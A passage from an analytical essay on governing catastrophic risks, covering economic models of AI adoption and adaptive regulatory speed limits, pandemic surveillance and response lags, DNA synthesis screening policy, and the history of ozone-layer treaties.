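If the catastrophe is coming anyway, a larger stock can only make it worse, and *D*′ measures by how much. If it is not, a larger stock might trigger it and cause the whole loss *D*. *H* is the chance of that for each small increase in the stock. The fraction in front discounts harm that arrives late. With a discount rate of 3%, it is 0.77 for an average delay of ten years and 0.40 for fifty. A long delay therefore makes risky growth look less harmful and its results harder to see.

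Fatalism is optimal when *Q*ᴱ is below *Q*ᴰ, which happens when shrinking the stock would do little to reduce the damage from the catastrophe. If the stock starts low, the planner then lets it grow and eventually stops somewhere between the two targets. A larger legacy at that point goes with a higher final level, because the planner would rather enjoy the benefits while they last. In a simple model of a carbon budget, Liski and Salanié find a critical legacy above which the best policy is to keep emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

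Caution is optimal when *Q*ᴰ is below *Q*ᴱ, because a smaller stock would make the catastrophe much less harmful. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater who hears the ice crack and turns back towards the shore before it breaks. If the legacy is large enough, the planner cuts the stock sharply. If no catastrophe occurs, the legacy shrinks and the planner lets the stock grow again, to *Q*ᴱ or its earlier peak, whichever is higher.

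They simulated both cases for a pandemic in which too many infections might collapse the health system. When the planner cared mostly about the economy, *Q*ᴱ was 50 infections and *Q*ᴰ was 110, in arbitrary units. Infections started at 32 and rose to a level between those two, which was higher if the initial legacy was larger. When the planner cared mostly about deaths, infections started at 230, and any positive legacy led at first to a complete lockdown, which lasted longer if the legacy was larger. But infections later returned to 230 in every run where the catastrophe had not occurred.

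Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had fairly lenient rules during COVID-19 while Finland and Norway moved early to suppress infections. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. Their explanation is plausible, but Liski and Salanié infer the beliefs from the policies and from statements like Tegnell's, and the governments could also have diverged because they weighed lives and the economy differently.

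The fatalistic result applies only if cutting back would do little to limit the damage, and the only way to limit damage in the model is to change the stock. A real government might also stockpile vaccines or build defences, and continued growth could leave it less time to do so. People who profit from an activity also have an interest in claiming that it is too late to stop. If they are wrong, acting on that claim could cause an avoidable catastrophe.

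### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In Liski and Salanié's model, growth creates a danger that becomes apparent as time passes, which weakens the case for expanding first and checking later. Other economists have studied cases where growth itself produces information about the danger, and their advice depends heavily on which kind of learning they assume.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study pure learning by waiting. A new technology, such as generative AI, grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy. It may also lead to a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. A planner should adopt it in a sector once

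gain today > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × discounted loss from being stuck with it.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the disaster's arrival rate if it is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls according to the same Bayesian formula as the legacy, and adoption spreads from the least harmful sectors to the most harmful.

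In their illustration, they start *μ* at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser misuses. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and damages would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. By the formula above, the chance of danger would have fallen to about 3.3% after 40 years without a disaster and 1.2% after 60.

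Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damages are large. This is because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, and because faster growth puts more of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. When a sector's damages are smaller than its output, faster growth means adoption should be faster, though still gradual.

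In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since social media platforms could profit from disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax slows adoption without changing the order. Regulators can change the order by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

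All of this relies on the assumption that the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so a planner can learn as much with no adoption as with full adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they admit that early adoption may increase the risk or speed up learning.

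Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a real harm during the first equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology, so nobody learns anything if adoption is zero. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

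Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful (with *d* greater than *b*), *μ* the chance that it is, and *δ* the discount factor. If adoption is reversible, adopting everywhere at once is worth *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*, because the planner will drop the technology after discovering a harm. This is positive if

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

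The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff in the same proof implies a plus. With invented values of *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, the limit is about 39%, compared with 25% without any learning. The next table uses Gans's payoffs with these values to show how much of the economy should adopt in the first period.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
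| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 28% | None | All | 42% |
| 35% | None | All | None |

Learning by doing therefore makes a fairly pessimistic planner willing to try the technology, but irreversibility makes that planner much less willing. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommends running small experiments instead of pausing, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

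Another paper on AI regulation, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), is harder to classify. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, list it with Gans's work under learning by doing, but Gans says that it models "beta testing", which can reveal a harm without adoption. The distinction matters to a regulator because a test that needs no adoption can continue during a pause on deployment.

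Gans's argument is convincing for harms that grow with use and show up early. He says that the recent push for regulation is mostly about such harms, including job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His argument is much weaker for catastrophes because, like Attanasi and Montesano, he assumes that losses grow in proportion to scale, and in his model society always survives the first period to use what it has learned. More adoption does not provide a useful warning if the first clear evidence of danger could be the catastrophe itself. Society also learns little by waiting unless someone is doing research or watching earlier uses.

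### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators will rarely know in advance how much of the learning will come from the passage of time and how much from scaling up the technology. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm learns in both ways. It chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. What it learns one way can change how it interprets what it learned the other way. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years.

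The technology is either good, in which case society gains from a larger scale, or bad, in which case society loses. The firm is biased towards risk because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator first works out how it would scale the technology itself, using only its own information, and then makes that path the cap. Suppose it would choose a scale of 10 this year, then go to 30 next year if no warning appeared but stay at 10 if one did. The firm's cap would be 10 this year and either 30 or 10 next year, depending on the warning. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it.

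They prove that this rule gives society the best possible worst-case outcome, whatever the firm learns and however strong its bias. The regulator cannot guarantee more than it would get by running the technology itself, because the firm might know nothing extra. It is harder to show that the regulator never gets less. A firm that stays below the cap gives up gains now because it has had bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, slowing down is good for society whenever it is good for the firm.

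Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. They prove that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and optimal in the worst case. A government could therefore adopt it without having to bind its successors.

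Using an earlier model with only learning by doing, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) showed in *Robust Technology Regulation* that a simple tax on development can fail when harms are rare and extreme. Each step without a disaster makes the firm a little more optimistic, which can be enough for it to continue even though society, with the same beliefs, would want it to stop. Under such a tax, society's worst-case losses have no limit. A strict quota stops development however optimistic the firm has become.

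Time may also allow people to make a technology safer. In an extension of the 2026 model, a bad technology can become good as researchers find safeguards or governments build institutions, but this gets harder as the scale increases. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and fixing it would take twenty years on average. After ten years of work, the chance would be about 12%, even if nobody had learned whether it was dangerous to begin with. Koh and Sanguanmoo state that both results still hold if the regulator accounts for these improvements when setting the cap. This seems to be the best economic argument for slowing down when evidence is unlikely to arrive in time, but it depends on people using the time to work on safeguards.

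### What the speed limit takes for granted

The guarantee holds whatever the firm knows or wants, but it doesn't protect against the regulator's mistaken beliefs, because the regulator and the firm start with the same estimate of the danger. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high, and nobody can reverse the growth that follows. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now seems premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. If harm can take a decade to appear, a few years without it are weak evidence for that judgement.

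The cap also has to be enforced. In the model, the penalty for exceeding it is infinite, so no firm does. A real firm will weigh its gain against the chance of detection and the size of the fine. If exceeding the cap is worth $1 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, the fine has to be more than $2 billion to deter the firm, and even that may not deter a firm that might go bankrupt. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave monitoring and enforcement as open questions.

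To enforce a cap, the regulator must be able to measure scale. If it sees only 80% of an activity, a cap of 100 permits 125. It could lower the cap to 80 to compensate, but this would not help much if the hidden activity were the most reckless. In the model, scale is a single number that can stand for development or deployment. With AI, it could mean computing power, the number of users or what a system can do, and a company could stay below a cap on one of these while growing quickly on another.

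Rival jurisdictions are probably the most serious problem, because the model has one regulator and one firm. In the invented example from the previous section, pausing during a perfect study cost 13.2, while permitting the activity cost 6 + 96*h*, where *h* is the chance of a catastrophe during the study if the danger is real. If *h* is 15% and the whole risk arises at home, permitting costs 20.4, so the pause is clearly better. But if two thirds of the risk comes from other countries that carry on during the pause, and everyone restricts the activity once the study confirms the danger, the pause costs about 22.9, which is more than permitting. The pause is worthwhile only if less than about half of the risk comes from abroad.

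This calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the other countries' behaviour as fixed. Liski and Salanié report that an earlier version of their paper gave an example in which two countries share the same legacy and one country's commitment to stop emitting could lead the other to stop too. They contrast this with ordinary shared resources, where one party's restraint usually encourages the others to take more.

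## Why does early detection not guarantee an early response?

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the cap on a technology adjusts as soon as a warning appears. Governments are slower because officials have to check the warning, find out what caused it and agree on what to do. Meanwhile, a danger such as an epidemic keeps growing.

### From signal to effect

The path from a danger to protection has five steps:

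1. Signal: a person or an instrument picks up something unusual, such as a cluster of odd pneumonias.
2. Confirmation: a second test or observer rules out a mistake.
3. Attribution: investigators work out what is causing the problem, where it comes from and how it spreads.
4. Decision: someone with the authority to act chooses a measure.
5. Effect: the measure starts to reduce the harm. A vaccine, for example, protects people only after they have received it and their immune systems have had time to respond.

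The detection lag, *D*, runs from the start of the danger until it is confirmed. The response lag, *R*, covers the rest. Attribution is part of the response lag because people can recognise an outbreak before they know its source. However, officials sometimes act before attribution is complete.

If *H* is the time from the start of the danger until the harm becomes irreversible, monitoring can prevent that harm only if

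*D* + *R* < *H*.

Suppose *H* is 90 days, detection takes 60 days and the response takes another 60. If a better instrument cuts detection to 40 days, the total is still 100 days, so the protection comes too late.

Epidemics rarely have a single point of no return, and every death is irreversible, so speed matters throughout. If infections double every *T* days, acting Δ days earlier multiplies the number of infections at the time of action by 2^(−Δ/*T*). With a doubling time of five days, acting ten days earlier means two fewer doublings and so a quarter as many infections, for example 10,000 instead of 40,000. The effect is the same whichever of the five steps is shortened. The formula holds only in the early phase, before immunity or changes in behaviour slow the growth.

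### False alarms

Officials have good reason to check a signal before they act on it. For example, a test might run every day, give a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and watch for an event that comes once in ten years. Over ten years, it would run about 3,650 times and raise about four false alarms. If it also caught the one real event, only about one alarm in five would be real. An official who receives an alarm should therefore expect it to be false, even though the test is right on 99.9% of ordinary days.

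More instruments produce more false alarms. If 30 cities each run the test, and the event happens in one of them once every ten years, there are about 110 false alarms for every real one.

Confirming alarms with a second test can remove most of the false ones. Suppose an independent test takes two days, wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms and misses 5% of real events. In the single-city case, confirmed false alarms fall to about 0.18 per decade, and 84% of confirmed alarms are real. But infections that double every five days grow by about a third during the two-day check, and would quadruple during a ten-day one. The second test also needs different sources of error from the first, because repeating a test that reacts to the wrong organism will produce the same wrong answer.

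Some responses are worth starting before an alarm is confirmed. If one alarm in 4.65 is real, acting on an unconfirmed alarm is worthwhile when the loss it would prevent in a real event is more than about 4.65 times the loss it would cause. Telling hospitals what to look for probably meets that condition, but closing an airport on the same evidence may not.

### What sequencing can find, and how soon

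Most laboratory tests for pathogens look for a specific, known one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle find a virus that nobody has seen before. Sewage is useful to sample because it carries material from people who never visit a doctor. But human viruses make up only about one in 10,000 of the sequences, according to McLaren (2026) in *New preprint*, and a new virus would at first be a tiny fraction of those.

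Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (2025), estimated the cost of detecting viruses by sequencing sewage. They combined sewage data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. They then calculated how much sequencing a site would need to collect 100 fragments of a virus, their working definition of detection, before a given share of the population had caught it.

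| Yearly cost per site | Detection before 1% have caught it | Detection before 0.01% have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norovirus-like virus | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| SARS-CoV-2-like virus | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2-like virus, with enrichment | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

The ranges are wide because the same level of infection left very different amounts of virus in different studies' samples, probably because both the sewers and the laboratory methods differed. Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces. Enrichment is cheap because it uses molecular probes to pick out viruses on a list, but it may make the system less sensitive to others.

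With a five-day doubling time, an outbreak takes about 33 days to grow from 0.01% to 1% of the population, so the more sensitive system detects it about a month earlier. For a SARS-CoV-2-like virus without enrichment, this earlier detection multiplies the yearly cost by 14 in one of the two cheaper cases and by 29 in the other.

Aeroplane waste may be a better sample than city sewage. McLaren describes an experiment at Boston's Logan airport in which human viruses were typically about 13 times more abundant, relative to other genetic material, in aeroplane waste than in the city's sewage. If one person in 1,000 had SARS-CoV-2, the sequencing needed to find it would cost about $75 for an aeroplane sample and $1,000 for a municipal one. However, the analysis covers only four days at one airport, and an aeroplane sample comes from far fewer people, so it could miss a rare infection. Jauns.lv's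 *Zinātnieki*, a Latvian news report, describes a longer American and British pilot for known viruses, which tested 424 samples from flights between the two countries over about ten months. The pilot detected the XEC variant of COVID-19 four weeks before the variant spread widely in the United States.

The largest public collection of untargeted sewage data comes from CASPER, an American network. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* reports 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people in nine states. The data track known trends in COVID-19 and influenza well. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation that works with the network, reports that CASPER once detected a single measles case in an area of over a million people. The network has detected measles 21 times, but nobody has worked out how many cases it missed.

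CASPER's fastest warning so far reached a local health partner seven days after the sample was collected on 9 March 2026. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows 2.6-fold in that time. SecureBio hopes to cut the delay to five days and eventually three. At the same growth rate, going from seven days to three would mean about 43% fewer infections by the time the partner is notified, even if detection became no more sensitive.

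Sequencing also produces false alarms. *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses*, by SecureBio's detection group under its earlier name, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, describes software that looks for signs of engineering. It raised 14 alerts from 35 billion pairs of sequence fragments. Reviewers could quickly dismiss 13, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. At the same rate, CASPER's 1.2 trillion pairs would produce about 480 alerts. SecureBio found that the growing number of flagged fragments threatened to overwhelm its reviewers, so it now has AI models handle the clear-cut cases. This has cut the human workload by about 80%.

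Environmental sampling is most valuable for early warning when a disease spreads without obvious symptoms. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* used a model to compare environmental sampling, wearable sensors and symptom tracking. Environmental sampling was the fastest and wearables came second, but both lost their advantage when the disease was highly transmissible or caused obvious symptoms. The effect of obvious symptoms makes sense, since people who are visibly ill soon go to clinics anyway.

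### BioWatch

The United States has run BioWatch, a system for detecting biological attacks, since 2003. Samplers in more than 30 cities draw air through filters, staff collect the filters, and laboratories test them for the DNA of a few pathogens. It can take 12 to 36 hours to learn whether one is present. The aim was to hand out antibiotics before exposed people fell ill, when treatment works best, so *H* is only a matter of days.

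The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed BioWatch in 2015. The system had produced 149 positive results from 2003 to 2014, none of them connected to an attack. Officials attributed them to naturally occurring organisms. The auditors also found that the Department of Homeland Security had no reliable information about how large an attack the system could detect, and advised against upgrades until it did. The department had already cancelled an automated version that would have given results within about six hours.

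Many of these alarms came from real DNA on the filters rather than laboratory errors, so repeating the test would have found it again. Officials needed to know whether the DNA came from the local soil or from a weapon, and faster machines would not have helped them determine this. In an earlier review, a committee of the National Academies had stressed that BioWatch could help only if a large airborne attack occurred near a sampler and used a pathogen on the program's list. The committee also wanted closer links with the public health officials who would have to act on a result.

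None of BioWatch's 149 positive results came from an attack, so a positive result meant very little by itself. But this is weaker evidence against the system than it seems, because no large airborne attack happened in those years to test whether BioWatch would detect one.

### After the alarm

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alarm at the time. It knew of 98 cases outside China, in 18 countries. By 11 March, when it first called the outbreak a pandemic, it knew of about 37,000 cases outside China. The count had doubled roughly every 4.8 days, although some of the increase came from more testing.

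The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events at the request of the organisation's member states, reported in May 2021 that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. The panel also called February 2020 "a lost month" in which most countries waited to see what would happen. At the observed rate, cases would multiply about threefold in eight days and about 65-fold in the 29 days of February.

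The panel had the benefit of hindsight. In February officials did not know how readily people without symptoms spread the virus, and some remembered that critics had accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating the influenza pandemic of 2009. Also, no rule made beforehand tied the declaration to a stated response, so it was not a trigger in the strict sense. It came with recommendations, but governments had not committed to act on them by a certain date. I put more weight on this than on the eight days, because an earlier declaration might just have started the waiting earlier.

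H5N1 influenza in American dairy cattle is a more recent case. Scientists at the US Department of Agriculture and several universities estimated from the virus's genomes that it passed from a wild bird to cattle around the end of 2023. In early 2024, vets in Texas noticed cows eating less and giving less milk. The department confirmed the virus on 25 March, by which time it had probably been spreading for several months.

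The first national measure came fairly quickly, on 29 April, five weeks after confirmation. It required farmers to test lactating cows before moving them across state lines. But most other testing remained voluntary, and a positive result could cost a farmer money. The department did not order nationwide testing of milk until 6 December, more than eight months after confirmation. By then it knew of infections in about 700 herds in 15 states, and dozens of people, mostly farm workers, had caught the virus.

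The delay did not lead to a pandemic, because the virus had not adapted to spread between people. If it had adapted in the summer of 2024, officials would have known little about where it was. The slow response included a failure to expand monitoring, so detection and response are less distinct in practice than in the formula.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Detection can also lead directly to a restriction. Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fulfil, delay or reject the order.

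This arrangement avoids most of the difficulties above. The supplier keeps the DNA until the check is complete, so the response lag is close to zero. The same company detects the problem and decides how to respond. A false alarm usually means a delayed parcel and some questions for a legitimate researcher, so suppliers can tolerate many more false alarms than a city can when deciding whether to hand out antibiotics.

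The United States took a long time to require nucleic acid screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a revision in 2023 and then to a condition of federal funding. The White House published the resulting framework in April 2024. In May 2025, an executive order required officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House to ask whether a replacement existed.

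The new U.S. policy on DNA screening came on 5 November 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under verified conditions. Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

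The requirement does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration can change it. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend it, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. An open letter in June 2026 also called for mandatory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), its signatories included the heads of several leading AI companies and American makers of synthetic DNA. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August that British ministers were considering a law, but that the government had so far only issued guidance.

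Gaps in coverage matter more in synthesis screening than in sewage monitoring, because someone with bad intentions can look for a supplier that does not screen. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's suppliers are Chinese, so an American rule would leave many uncovered. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. That seems plausible for large exporters but less so for firms that sell mainly at home.

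Screening also needs upkeep. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in *Science* that found a weakness in screening software. Companies fixed it before the study was published. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that because of technical advances, current screening is not enough on its own. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds and promotes screening, so they have little reason to exaggerate its limits. They still expect improved screening to work, but they also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement.

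### Response capacity or better detection?

Several governments are expanding detection. Britain's health security agency, UKHSA, has £3 million over two years to extend sewage monitoring to hospitals and transport hubs. Mint's *India expands wastewater surveillance beyond covid to track 15 pathogen groups* reports that India hopes for up to two weeks' warning before a surge in hospital admissions. IFP, an American think tank, recommends spending up to $100 million a year on a federal sequencing system.

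One objection is that the money should go to response capacity first. In February 2020, governments had a clear alarm and most made little use of it, which supports this view. Cost is another argument for it. The Nucleic Acid Observatory guesses that about $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus that sheds like SARS-CoV-2 before 0.2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. Suppose, for illustration, that control becomes impossible once 10% have caught it. If infections double every five days, an alarm at 0.2% leaves about 28 days to respond. A response that takes 40 days would need the alarm 12 days sooner, and detection would have to be about five times as sensitive.

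If cost rises in proportion to sensitivity, this would cost nearly $8 million a year, and another 12 days of warning would raise the total to about $40 million. Sequencing in bulk is cheaper, so these figures may be too high, but each extra day of warning still tends to cost more than the last. Cutting 12 days from the response would have the same effect as the first increase in sensitivity. Some of those days may be cheap to save, for instance if officials agree beforehand who can order emergency testing. Saving others, for instance by producing vaccines faster, is very expensive.

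Detection without a response protects nobody, but hospitals, mask stockpiles and spare laboratory capacity are useful even if the first warning comes from sick patients. Response capacity therefore has a stronger claim than detection to be funded first for diseases that make people visibly ill soon after infection. These are also the diseases for which environmental sampling had the least advantage in RAND's model.

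When an infection spreads silently, however, spending on response cannot help until somebody finds it. HIV circulated for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, and better-prepared hospitals would not have shortened that delay.

Early detection can work well when a government has the means to respond. In 2013 Israeli laboratories found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat, and health officials gave children oral vaccine that summer. No child was paralysed. Israel had a test for the virus, an effective vaccine and health workers who could deliver it. A government cannot count on having any of these for a new pathogen. According to Brown University, scientists still cannot reliably estimate how many infections a sewage reading represents, which makes officials less willing to act on it. The university also says few studies have rigorously tested whether such monitoring is worth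 its cost.

A cheap way to connect detection to response is to let a weak signal trigger a modest response. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* recommends monitoring large populations broadly and starting more targeted sampling when signs of an outbreak appear. For example, a city could decide beforehand that a suspicious sewage reading will send staff to collect nasal swabs the next day. If the reading is false, the city has paid for some swabs, but if it is real, officials learn much sooner who is ill and where.

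## Has monitoring led to binding international limits?

Israel could respond to polio in its sewage on its own, but when a danger crosses borders, a binding limit needs the agreement of governments that may distrust one another. Two of the longest records of such limits concern the ozone layer and nuclear tests. In both cases, scientists monitored the danger for decades and states signed treaties to restrict it, but the order of events only partly supports the idea that monitoring led to the treaties. Some restrictions came before the decisive measurements, and states did not agree to ban all nuclear tests until more than 25 years after seismologists had become able to check for them.

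### How the ozone limits came about

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) then common in spray cans and foams, in the air over the Atlantic. He thought it was harmless. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gas would drift upwards until ultraviolet light broke it apart, and that the chlorine it released would destroy ozone.

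| Date | What scientists knew | What governments did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland describe the mechanism | Nothing binding |
| 1978 | Nobody has measured a loss they can blame on CFCs | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Models predict a gradual loss | Vienna Convention: duties to study and observe, no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a deep springtime loss over Antarctica | Nothing new |
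| September 1987 | The cause of the Antarctic loss is still in dispute | Montreal Protocol: richer countries must halve their CFC use by 1999 |
| March 1988 | An expert panel links the Antarctic loss to CFCs and reports losses further north | Nothing new |
| 1990 and 1992 | New assessments confirm the danger | Richer countries must stop using CFCs by 2000, then by 1996 |

American regulators restricted CFCs in aerosols on the basis of laboratory chemistry and models. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. These bans cost little because pump sprays and other propellants already existed.

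*The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) lists articles that cover research, systematic observation and the exchange of information, and leave any protocols for later. *Annex I* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) names the main scientific questions, such as how changes in ozone would affect the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. The Convention's preamble ("The World and Japan" Database, 1985) refers to precautionary measures "which have already been taken at the national and international levels", so some governments had restricted CFCs before they agreed to monitor the ozone layer together.

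The convention contained no cuts partly because evidence was missing, but also because each side proposed a rule that would mainly burden the other. The United States and its allies wanted everyone to adopt an aerosol ban like the one they already had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost it little because its factories had spare capacity.

Two months after the convention, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third. They could detect the decline because the station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

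The Antarctic ozone hole attracted public attention, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later wrote that it was not an issue in the talks. When the protocol was signed in 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the hole. The aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing. Many accounts, including Big Think's *Scientists shocked by massive emissions of a banned, ozone-destroying chemical*, nevertheless describe the protocol as a response to the hole.

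The case that monitoring led to binding limits is much stronger for the later cuts. The protocol requires its parties to review the limits at least every four years using expert assessments, and lets them tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. This is weaker than a trigger, because no particular measurement requires a set response. Still, within five years the parties had replaced a 50% cut with a full phase-out. According to Newsbeast's *Το όζον ανακάμπτει, η επαγρύπνηση συνεχίζεται*, the International Ozone Commission credits continuous monitoring with allowing scientists to judge the measures and propose changes. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) reports that countries have phased out over 99% of the controlled substances. If current policies continue, ozone should return to 1980 levels by 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

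### Substitutes and industry

The main rival explanation is that governments restricted CFCs once companies could sell something else. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if buyers would pay for them, and the American industry's lobby group backed international limits. American producers also had reason to prefer a treaty to new national rules, because a treaty would also bind their European competitors.

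This explains a good deal about the timing of the 1987 agreement. But the existing chemicals were cheap, stable and non-flammable, and companies looked for substitutes because the science led them to expect restrictions.

In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify a drastic cut in CFC production. The expert panel reported new measurements on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The substitutes it was developing made this affordable, but they had not changed that month, so the new findings seem to have determined the timing.

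Some of the substitutes later needed limits too. Hydrofluorocarbons do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in the 2016 Kigali Amendment the parties agreed to phase them down.

### CFC-11 after the ban

The protocol required every country to stop producing CFCs by 2010. Anyone who made CFC-11 after that for ordinary uses was breaking the rules, and atmospheric scientists could look for the gas itself. If *B* is the amount in the air and *τ* is how long it lasts there on average (about 57 years), then yearly emissions are

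*E* = *B*/*τ* + yearly change in *B*.

A slower fall in *B* therefore means higher emissions, unless *τ* has changed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They used a simple model to estimate that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

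Other causes were hard to rule out. Old foams and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but to explain the increase they would have had to start leaking about twice as fast as 15 years earlier. Winds in the upper atmosphere can also change how quickly the gas breaks down, and Montzka and colleagues thought that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase. They had two reasons to believe that the rest was real. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, as it would if someone in the north were emitting more. And at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia.

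Weather can mislead observers of the ozone hole in the same way. According to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), an unusually strong polar vortex caused that year's large hole, just a year after one of the smallest since 1992. Someone with data from only those two years would have concluded that the protocol was failing.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the global increase to eastern China. Nature Asia reports that emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts this at 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest because too few stations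 were close enough to other possible sources.

| Step | Date | Time since the rise began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions start to rise | About 2013 | – |
| Montzka and colleagues submit their paper | November 2017 | Nearly 5 years |
| The journal publishes it | May 2018 | Over 5 years |
| The parties ask for an investigation and China steps up inspections | Late 2018 | Nearly 6 years |
| Rigby and colleagues trace part of the rise | May 2019 | Over 6 years |
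| Emissions are back near their 2008–2012 level | 2019 | About 6 years |
| Scientists publish the decline | Early 2021 | About 8 years |

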